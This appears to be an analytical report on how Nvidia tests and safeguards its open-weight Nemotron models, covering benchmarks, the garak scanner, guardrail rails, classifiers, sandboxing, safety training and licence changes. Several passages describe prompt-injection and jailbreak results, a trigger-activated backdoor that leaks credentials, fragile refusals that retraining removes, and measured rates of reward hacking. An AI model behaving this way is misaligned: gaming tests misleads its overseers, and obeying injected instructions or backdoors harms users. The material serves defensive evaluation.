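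The benchmarks for manipulation are poor measures of it. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and FEVER tests whether it can tell if evidence supports a claim. Both reward accuracy, but a model that knows the truth may also be better at writing a convincing lie. GLUE is even less suitable because its tasks measure language comprehension, such as whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Simkin and colleagues nevertheless list it as a test for false or misleading content.

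BBQ and BOLD come closer to testing for large-scale discrimination. They can show that a model relies on stereotypes, but such discrimination usually happens through decisions, such as who gets a loan, which neither benchmark tests.

The other two benchmarks are broader. Simkin and colleagues suggest adapting ARC, a set of school science questions, to detect abilities that a model wasn't supposed to have. They describe AILuminate as one of the few benchmarks intended for frontier models and say it covers fairness, explainability and resistance to attacks.

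MLCommons, the organisation behind AILuminate, makes more modest claims. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that AILuminate tests only the hazards on its own list, using artificial single prompts and no sustained conversations. A good grade means that a model presents no more risk than a reference group of current models. Such a grade would reveal little about how Ultra behaves as an agent over several hours, and the standard would become weaker if the reference models became more dangerous.

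### How garak works

A conventional vulnerability scanner checks a computer network for known weaknesses, and garak does the same for a language model. Nvidia runs the project, and volunteers contribute new tests. A scan has three steps:

1. A probe sends the model prompts designed to provoke one kind of failure, such as revealing private data.
2. A detector examines each answer and decides whether the model failed.
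3. A report shows how often the model failed each probe.

If a probe sends 200 prompts to Quill, the hypothetical chatbot, and the detector flags 30 answers, Quill's failure rate is 15%. That rate depends on the detector. One that treats an apology as a sign of refusal will miss an answer in which Quill apologises and then helps anyway. The rate also depends on the set of probes, which keeps growing, so a model could do worse in June than in January without having changed. Anyone who publishes a result therefore also needs to give garak's version and the probes used.

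Garak's main advantage is speed. Simkin and colleagues say it covers far more scenarios than people could by hand, and engineers can repeat the scan whenever they change the model. It is weakest on attack techniques that nobody has added to it yet. Nvidia therefore uses the results to direct its human red team, whose members know a particular field and can change tactics when an attack fails. They also attack each guardrail separately to find which one is weak.

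Nvidia calls garak a "highest-priority assessment" before release, meaning that engineers should run it, but Simkin and colleagues don't specify which result would stop a release. A garak scan also can't replace a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that knows nothing about pathogens could fail many probes, and an expert model that reliably refuses could pass them.

### What a usable threshold would look like

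Simkin and colleagues set no pass mark for any benchmark, for red teaming or for garak. In its advice to developers, Nvidia recommends scanning a model with garak, retraining it and testing it again until the results meet "business and safety thresholds". The developers have to choose those thresholds themselves. For its own models, Nvidia would have to do the same, and a threshold for Quill might look like this:

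| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Help with biological weapons |
| Test | The biology questions in WMDP |
| Version tested | The weights alone, after testers have trained away refusals |
| Limit | 70% correct |
| Action | No release until biologists have tested whether Quill can help with practical tasks |

The 70% is only an illustration, and choosing the real figure would take expert judgement. Once Nvidia published that figure, outsiders could run the same test on the released weights and check whether the company had kept to its limit. This is an advantage of open models, since outsiders can't normally test the weights of a closed one.

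A company can also set a minimum standard for safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The leaderboard also estimates what an attacker would have to spend. A developer could use these measures to promise not to launch a service if someone could break its safeguards for less than a stated sum.

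A model that refuses everything will pass a test that limits only harmful answers. Scale AI avoids this by pairing each of Fortress's roughly 1,000 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject, and it scores harmful answers and needless refusals separately.

The number of prompts also affects how precisely a test measures the rate. Suppose Nvidia allows Quill to comply with no more than 5% of harmful requests. If Quill complies with 3 out of 100, its measured rate is 3%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be from 0.6% to 8.5%. If it complies with 30 out of 1,000, the range narrows to 2.0% to 4.3%, and Nvidia can be fairly sure that Quill meets the limit.

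Finally, testers need to examine what users will receive. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Nemotron 3 Ultra with Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 through software that added no guardrails and included a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) only when a benchmark required one. This is the right setup for testing a downloadable model, because Nvidia can't make users install anything else with it.

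### The safety results in the model cards

Nvidia reports Ultra's scores on about twenty benchmarks in its model card. They cover agents, reasoning, instruction following and long documents, but not safety. The closest is a test of how well the model avoids inventing facts, on which it scored 78.7. Four shorter documents, called subcards, deal with bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. The table shows what Nvidia reports in the benchmark list and the subcards about each kind of safety test:

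| Subject | What Nvidia reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | BBQ, in English only | None |
| Harmful content | Tests with a public Nvidia dataset and an internal one on minority sexuality | None |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | A warning that the model is more susceptible | None |
| garak | Nothing | None |
| Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities | Nothing | None |

The missing garak result stands out most because Nvidia gives the scan such high priority. Nvidia may well have run the scan and kept the report private, but that would not meet its promise to put such results in the model card.

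Nvidia names accuracy on BBQ in "ambiguous contexts" as a measure of bias. In these questions, the text doesn't contain enough information for an answer. A question might describe two job applicants and ask which one is bad with computers, and the right response is that nobody can tell. Nvidia also says it tested whether the model gives comparable results across nine characteristics, from age to religion. BBQ covers the same nine, so this is probably the same test. Nvidia doesn't give a score, so a bank can't judge whether Ultra is fit to help with loan applications.

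The tests for harmful content have a further weakness. Nvidia trained a filter on its Nemotron Content Safety Dataset, used the filter to remove harmful text from Ultra's training data, and then evaluated the finished model on the same dataset. If the dataset omits some kind of harm, the filter and the evaluation are both likely to miss it. The internal dataset provides a partial check, but only on one subject.

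The best evidence about Ultra's ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from scores Nvidia publishes to show how useful the model is. Ultra scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real software faults, and 56.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. An attacker needs similar skills, though neither test involves breaking into a system. Both tests are still more informative than MBPP, the benchmark Simkin and colleagues suggest adapting.

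Nvidia publishes most of Ultra's scores for both the standard version and a compressed one. Compression lowers the Terminal-Bench score by 2.5 points and makes almost no difference on many other tests. Safety scores might fall more. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Nvidia and Microsoft warn that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance, so a user who relied on the capability scores would not notice.

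Some of the card's wording also suggests that it came from a template and nobody checked it closely. Nvidia lists Korean twice among the supported languages, and its description of the intended users mentions "image content", although Ultra handles only text. Nvidia has a tool that writes model cards from a model's code and documents. In tests on other developers' models, Nvidia found it 76% accurate, or 28% when the documentation was missing. There is no evidence that Nvidia used the tool for Ultra, but users should be cautious about relying on any single line of the card.

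The later Nemotron 3.5 Lightning seems to follow the same pattern. According to a copy of its model card on Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B NVFP4*, Nvidia's release tests included knowledge and reasoning, instruction following, coding, tool use, agentic work and long documents. The list doesn't include safety, though it may be incomplete. Nvidia also published the test settings so that others can reproduce the scores, and it could do the same for a garak scan.

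### What outside testers found

The most informative independent result comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that tested Nemotron 3.5 Super VL for the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of leading models. Nvidia had released this open model by mid-October 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch reporting, says Nvidia's model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, with a score of 94.3%.

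UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes this figure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. The natural reading is that at least one of the 15 succeeds. If every attack had the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, then:

Probability of compromise = 1 − (1 − *p*)^15

The last column of the table gives this formula's estimate of the chance that a single attack works. The score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model, comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

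| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied chance per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open) | 94.3% | 17% |

Real attacks vary in strength, so the last column is only a rough guide. On these numbers, most individual attacks on Nvidia's model would fail, but someone who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. If Gray Swan instead averaged the success rates of the 15 attacks, nearly every attempt would work, which is a much worse result.

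The finding is consistent with Nvidia's warning about Ultra. Nvidia attributed the problem to training the model to follow instructions closely. Open weights don't fully explain the result, since Kimi also has open weights and did considerably better.

Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates, though two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had even higher rates of 50.9% and 62.8%. Reward hacking is a particular concern for developers because it can inflate a model's test scores.

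The tracker includes tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The press reports don't give a result for Nemotron on those tests.

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new safety tests for the tracker with Nvidia. Fakti.bg reports that these brought the total to 17, so Nvidia helped design most of the tests in a comparison that includes its own models. Nvidia's last place on prompt injection is fairly good evidence that its involvement didn't bias the results in its favour.

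Alice, an Nvidia partner that sells safety data and training, announced that it had helped the developer AI21 retrain Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Alice reported that the model's resilience to prompt injection rose by 41 points, and it considers the result competitive with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If the model had started from Gray Swan's result, its resilience would have risen from 5.7% to 46.7%, and attackers would still succeed more than half the time. Alice and Gray Swan may have measured different things, and Alice has a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, the announcement suggests that Nvidia could have made the model harder to manipulate before releasing it.

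### Model Risk Bench

On 1 December 2026, the day it announced Nemotron 4, Nvidia released free tools for finding and reducing the risks of AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Nvidia developed Model Risk Bench with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia had introduced this industry coalition in July, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, became its steward in September.

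Model Risk Bench combines a list of risks, tests for them, and methods for retraining a model on its weak points. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*, a report by a Chinese technology news site, describes how a company would use them:

1. It tests a model's capabilities and risks before choosing it.
2. It retrains the model to deal with the problems it found.
3. It repeats the tests to see whether the retraining worked.

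The framework's disinformation example lacks the last step. With Model Risk Bench, a team could compare the model's failure rate before and after retraining and base the frequency grade in Nvidia's formula on the result.

Cisco contributed models and tools for checking code security, tool calls, personal information, harmful content and a model's origin. Goodfire is working with Nvidia on software that checks a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent, which could catch problems that the model's answers don't reveal. Scale AI, Inflection AI, Reflection, Hirundo and Hugging Face also took part. The coalition is not a neutral inspector, because most of these companies sell AI models or related services and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

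The list of risks is called the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy. Help Net Security reports that the joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia divides risks into five categories with 30 specific types. Anyone can propose changes on GitHub, a website for sharing software. The categories overlap with the framework's four hazards, but not evenly:

| Framework hazard | Closest category in the taxonomy | Fit |
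|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Close, though a company also has to worry about attacks on its own model |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Content | Weak, because weapons have no category of their own |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Human and AI interaction | Partial, because this can mean harm to a single user as well as mass influence |
| Discrimination at scale | Bias | Close |
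| – | Data protection | No matching hazard in the framework |

The structure suggests that Microsoft and Nvidia had ordinary business problems in mind. A bank that installs a chatbot worries about leaked customer data, biased answers and hijacked agents. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because the stranger would download a separate copy. Michael Scovetta, a security manager at Microsoft, similarly says that enterprises need to understand what could go wrong in the context where they use a model.

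This makes Model Risk Bench a good tool for companies, but not enough for deciding whether to publish a powerful model. Nvidia has to consider everyone who might download the weights, including people who will never run a safety test. A test of harmful requests can cover part of that risk by checking whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, but it doesn't show how much the model could help once someone had removed its refusals. Nvidia would also need to test capabilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, against limits it sets before seeing the results.

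The taxonomy is already influencing independent tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built it into its Safety Index, which covers both open and closed models. The index uses both harmful and legitimate requests, so a developer can't improve its position by making a model refuse everything. Gray Swan's 12 tests with Nvidia cover nearly the same five areas. A shared list makes results easier to compare, but if catastrophic misuse is only a small part of the list, several evaluations could all cover it too little.

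These tests also can't show whether a company has received the model that Nvidia published, because someone may have altered the file before passing it on. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this danger by hiding a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. A particular trigger made the model reveal a project's passwords and keys, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check a model file's digital signature, to confirm that the file matches the original, before testing the model's behavior.

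## Guardrail software once the weights are public

Tests can reveal a model's weaknesses before a company builds a product with it. To reduce the risk while people are using the product, Nvidia offers NeMo Guardrails, a free, open-source program that sits between a language model and everything it interacts with. Whoever runs the model decides whether to install it.

### One request, five rails

Simkin and colleagues describe five kinds of "rail", each of which checks a different point in a conversation. Suppose a bank uses Quill, the hypothetical chatbot, for customer service. A customer types in a card number, complains that the bank charged it twice and asks for a refund:

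1. The input rail checks the message before it reaches Quill. It can reject the message, which stops all further processing, or change it, for example by masking the card number.
2. The dialog rail works with a standardised version of the message, such as "asks for refund", and decides what happens next. It can let Quill write a reply, start an action or send an answer that the bank wrote in advance.
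3. The retrieval rail checks the passages that the system finds in the bank's documents. It can drop a passage or mask part of it, such as another customer's name.
4. The execution rail checks what Quill sends to the bank's refund tool and what the tool sends back. The bank could use it to stop any refund above $100.
5. The output rail checks Quill's reply. It can block the reply or remove private details from it.

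Developers choose the checks for each rail. The library includes a jailbreak detector, Microsoft's Presidio for finding personal data, programs that look for false or invented claims, and content filters from Nvidia and Meta. Developers can add checks as new threats appear, without retraining the model.

The retrieval and execution rails matter most for a model like Ultra, which Nvidia says is more susceptible to prompt injection. A retrieval rail could drop a web page that contains hidden instructions. If it missed them, an execution rail could still block the resulting tool call. Simkin and colleagues recommend this kind of layering so one failure doesn't leave the product unprotected.

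### Filters before and after a video

Nvidia uses the same approach for Cosmos, its family of models that generate video for training robots and vehicles. A first set of filters, pre-Guard, deals with the user's request:

1. A version of Meta's Llama Guard that Nvidia retrained on its own safety data looks for harmful requests.
2. A blocklist searches for forbidden words. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "killing" matches "kill", and compares only whole words, so "skill" doesn't.
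3. Another model rewrites the request in more detail, which also removes some unsafe material.

After Cosmos generates a video, post-Guard checks it. A classifier blocks harmful scenes, and a second filter blurs faces. Checking the output is useful because a harmless request can still produce a harmful video, which no check of the request would catch.

The blocklist also shows why filters annoy people. A word list can't distinguish a request to "shoot" a person from a request to "shoot" a film, so it has to block both or allow both. The retrained Llama Guard can use context, but it also makes mistakes.

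### Classifiers and false alarms

In March 2026, Nvidia introduced Nemotron 3 Content Safety, a safety classifier with 4 billion parameters that examines text and images together and classifies them as safe or unsafe. Developers can also have it add a label from a list of 23 categories, such as harassment, violence and unauthorised advice. It runs faster without the labels.

In *Building NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Agents*, a post for developers, Nvidia reports that the classifier was about 84% accurate on a set of multilingual benchmarks and beat its alternatives. Its successor, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, came out in June 2026, is about the same size and has 24 categories. Nvidia says developers can also use it to judge a model's answers in tests or to reward safe answers during training.

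Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake: letting harmful content through and blocking harmless content. The second is a false positive, and Nvidia doesn't give a false-positive rate in the post. The rate makes a large difference because most requests are harmless. Suppose Quill receives 100,000 requests a day, 1% of them are harmful, and a classifier with 84% accuracy makes mistakes equally often on both kinds:

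| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 840 | 15,840 |
| Allowed | 160 | 83,160 |

About 95% of the blocked requests would be harmless. The real share is probably much lower, because benchmarks tend to contain difficult cases and most bank customers ask simple questions. But a bank can't calculate that share from the 84%, so it would have to test the classifier on its own customers' messages.

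A second classifier doesn't solve the problem. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, the two together would miss 2.6% of harmful requests instead of 16%, but they would block 29% of harmless ones instead of 16%. If both classifiers made exactly the same mistakes, adding the second would change neither rate.

False positives give even an honest operator a reason to loosen a filter or switch it off, and cost can be another. NeMo Guardrails and the weights of Nvidia's newer classifiers are free, but Nvidia also sells ready-to-run versions of its models called NIM microservices. These require a licence listed at $4,500 per graphics chip per year. Researchers have found that determined users can evade filters of this kind, so even an operator who pays for them can't rely on them completely.

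### OpenShell

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can reach only the files, tools and connections its operator allows. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't have to recognise that something is dangerous. Nvidia's sandbox for agents is OpenShell, and a companion program, NemoClaw, runs agent software inside it.

Suppose Quill is working as a programming assistant and a hidden instruction tells it to delete the company's customer records. An execution rail can stop the deletion if it flags the command as harmful. In a sandbox without access to the records, the command fails even if nothing flags it. The sandbox can't help if Quill needs those records to do its work, because the operator then has to give Quill access to them.

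OpenShell fits Nvidia's advice that an agent's tools create most of its risk, although running an agent in a sandbox doesn't change its autonomy score in the PRA. Nvidia names Microsoft, Red Hat, SAP and ServiceNow among the companies involved with OpenShell. These companies have systems and customers to protect from a misbehaving agent, but someone who wants an agent to attack other people's systems has no reason to run it in a sandbox.

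### The disinformation score, hosted and downloaded

When Nvidia runs a model on its own servers, it can install safeguards in one place. Simkin and colleagues suggest requiring a personal key for access, checking the identity of heavy users, capping requests and blocking people who try to get around the rules. In August 2026, Nvidia counted 52 million calls to Ultra on its service over 30 days. A better filter there could cover all such calls at once, whereas on a private server it would work only after the operator installed it.

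Nvidia's disinformation example, with its prompt filter, rate limit and hidden watermark, shows how much depends on this. Suppose the disinformation is frequent, permanent, instantaneous, latent and uniform, which gives a score of 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. If each control works fully, it moves its grade from the worst value to the best:

| Who runs the model | Controls that work | Calculation | Score |
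|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | All three | 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 1) | 3.75 |
| Someone who downloaded it | Prompt blocking only | 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) | 12 |
| Someone who downloaded it | Watermark only | 4 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 1) | 24 |
| Someone who downloaded it | Rate limit only | 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 1) | 30 |
| Someone who downloaded it | None | 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) | 48 |

Even on Nvidia's servers, the score of 3.75 is a best case. If the prompt filter lowered the frequency only from high to medium, the score would be 3 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 11.25.

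All three controls depend on whoever runs the model. This includes the watermark, even though it ends up in the text itself, because the software Simkin and colleagues describe adds it while the model generates its output. They mention several open-source tools that "may be used" for hidden watermarks. Nvidia also encourages visible labels, but leaves them to the developers who use its models.

Most people who download Ultra are probably businesses or researchers, and many will install some guardrails. But the hazard comes from the few who want to spread disinformation, and they have good reason to leave out all three. An average across all users would therefore be misleading. For this hazard, Nvidia should record the 48 when it publishes the weights, even if its own service scores much lower.

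Accidents are different because the organization running the model usually wants to prevent them as much as Nvidia does. If Quill might reveal a patient's diagnosis, for example, the hospital that runs it will probably install an output rail. Nvidia could reasonably give guardrails some credit for preventing such accidents in an open model, provided it tells users which guardrails it has assumed.

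### Safety trained into the weights

Nvidia can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. This changes the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets the safeguard without installing anything.

In *Safeguard Agentic AI Systems with the NVIDIA Safety Recipe*, Nvidia describes a method that it published in 2025 for doing this with open models. Developers test a model, train it on examples of safe answers written by the same model or a close relative, and test it again. Nvidia reports these results for one open-weight model:

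| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 88% | 94% |
| Security | 56% | 63% |

Nvidia calls these gains of 6% and 7%, though they are percentage points. The first is better than it sounds, because it halved the share of answers that failed the test, from 12% to 6%. The second is a gain in the model's garak score, which is harder to interpret because it is the share of probes on which the model did better than average, not the share of attacks it resisted. With a score of 63%, the model was still no better than average on more than a third of the probes.

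Nvidia found no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. It measured content safety with its own dataset and judge model, but also with an outside benchmark, WildGuardTest, which makes the result more convincing. Nvidia still recommends guardrails after the training because "there is always residual risk".

Inflection, one of the companies that worked on Model Risk Bench, reports a larger change. It retrained Nemotron 3 Super and says the share of unacceptable responses on child safety fell from 19% to 1%. The results suggest Nvidia left room for improvement when it released Super. They don't show that Inflection's method is better, because the figures are Inflection's own and the two companies measured different things.

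Retraining can also weaken a model's safeguards. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that trained-in safeguards are often fragile, and that even harmless new training data can sometimes weaken a model's refusals. Safeguards seem to last longer if the developer removes dangerous material before the main training run, because the model then lacks some of that knowledge even if its refusals fail. But someone can still train the model on the missing material or supply it in a prompt.

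This is a problem for careful users as well as malicious ones. A hospital that retrains Ultra on its own records could weaken the model's refusals without noticing, because it would still do its medical work well. The hospital would need to repeat the safety tests after each round of training, as Nvidia's recipe already requires.

Training and guardrails fail in different circumstances. A refusal trained into a model protects against someone who downloads the model and uses it unchanged, but a guardrail on Nvidia's servers doesn't. Someone with the skill and computing power to retrain the model can remove the refusal, and doing so takes much less computing power with Nano than with Ultra.

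### What the licences require

If Nvidia can't technically stop people from removing safeguards, it could still forbid them to. It once did so in a licence that covered some of its open models, but the licence for Ultra has no such rule. The terms changed several times in two years:

- In June 2024, Nvidia (2024) published the first version of its Open Model License. It prohibited illegal surveillance, harassment and deception, but had no rule about guardrails.
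- By April 2025, Nvidia (2025) had added one. Anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail "contained in the Model" automatically lost their rights under the licence.
- In October 2025, Nvidia (2025) softened the rule. Users could now remove a guardrail if they had a "substantially similar" one that suited their use.
- In December 2025, Nvidia (2025) introduced a separate Nemotron Open Model License, which is irrevocable and has no guardrail rule. Users lose their rights only if they sue someone over patents or copyright in the model or its output.
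- In April 2026, Nvidia (2026) released the Open Model Agreement, which covers the multimodal Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and has almost identical terms.
- In May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a licence for AI models, and announced that Nvidia would adopt it for future Nemotron releases. Nvidia released Ultra under it a week later.

The OpenMDW 1.1 licence lets people use the model "without restriction". They must keep the licence and copyright notices when they pass the model on, and they lose their rights if they file a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. They keep their rights if they remove a safeguard or use the model to cause harm, though harmful uses may still be illegal.

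The guardrail rule seems to have stopped applying to Nemotron 3 Super after its release. At the launch in March 2026, VentureBeat reported that the model came under the October 2025 licence, and described that licence's guardrail rule as one of two "red lines" for companies. By August, Nvidia was listing Super under the Nemotron licence, which doesn't have the rule. Either Nvidia changed the terms or VentureBeat named the wrong licence.

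Users could easily miss such a change. Nvidia's Hugging Face pages for the weights of Nano, Super and Ultra only link to the licence text, which is on another website. A change there would leave no trace in the models' files. Nvidia does include the licence text with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

The old rule was weaker than it looks. It covered only guardrails "contained in the Model", so a company that installed NeMo Guardrails separately and later removed it might not have broken the rule. It is also unclear whether a refusal trained into the model counts as a guardrail. The penalty was losing the right to use the model, which would probably not deter someone planning to use it for fraud.

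It could still have been useful against businesses. If a company had offered a version of Nemotron without refusals, Nvidia could have argued that the company had lost the right to distribute it, and asked hosting sites to take it down. Nvidia can't make that argument for Ultra under OpenMDW. It also loses a control described in its own framework. Simkin and colleagues list licences that ban certain uses as one way to make a hazard more predictable, but Ultra's licence doesn't ban any uses.

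There are good reasons for the change, however. Testers need to switch off a model's guardrails to learn what a malicious user could get from it, and under the April 2025 licence, a researcher who did so could have lost the right to use the model. The October exception didn't clearly solve this problem, because a replacement guardrail would defeat the purpose of the test.

The new terms also bring Nvidia closer to what many people mean by open source. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) of the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative, which decides whether licences meet its definition of open source, to approve OpenMDW 1.1. The definition requires that users can modify the work and use it in any field. A rule against removing guardrails would restrict modification, so Nvidia would have struggled to keep the rule and still meet the definition. Dolan counted 19 Nvidia models under the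 new licence by August 2026.

Nvidia still prohibits bypassing a safety guardrail in its separate Community Model License. Its latest safety classifier, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, also has stricter terms than Ultra, the much more capable model it can be used to filter. Nvidia built the small classifier from Google's Gemma 3, so users must follow Google's policy on prohibited uses as well as OpenMDW.

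### Repairs and recalls

Open weights help defenders of computer systems. The security company CrowdStrike uses Nemotron in agents that look for vulnerabilities and incorrect settings, and it is adapting Lightning for security work. With a closed model, it would depend on the developer to allow such requests, and a filter that blocks attack code could also block a defender who needs to study it. Nvidia says that US agencies run customised versions of Nemotron on their own computers through the software company Palantir. The agencies can keep using the model even if Nvidia withdraws its own service.

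Outsiders can also repair a model without waiting for Nvidia, as Inflection's work on Super shows. If a developer publishes a safer version, others can test it and build on it, but only those who choose that version get the repair.

Hugging Face, which hosts the weights and which Nvidia has agreed to buy, could take a dangerous model off its site, along with any modified versions there. This would prevent some casual downloads and make the model harder to find. But it wouldn't delete copies people have already downloaded, and the licence lets anyone with a copy of Ultra repost it elsewhere.
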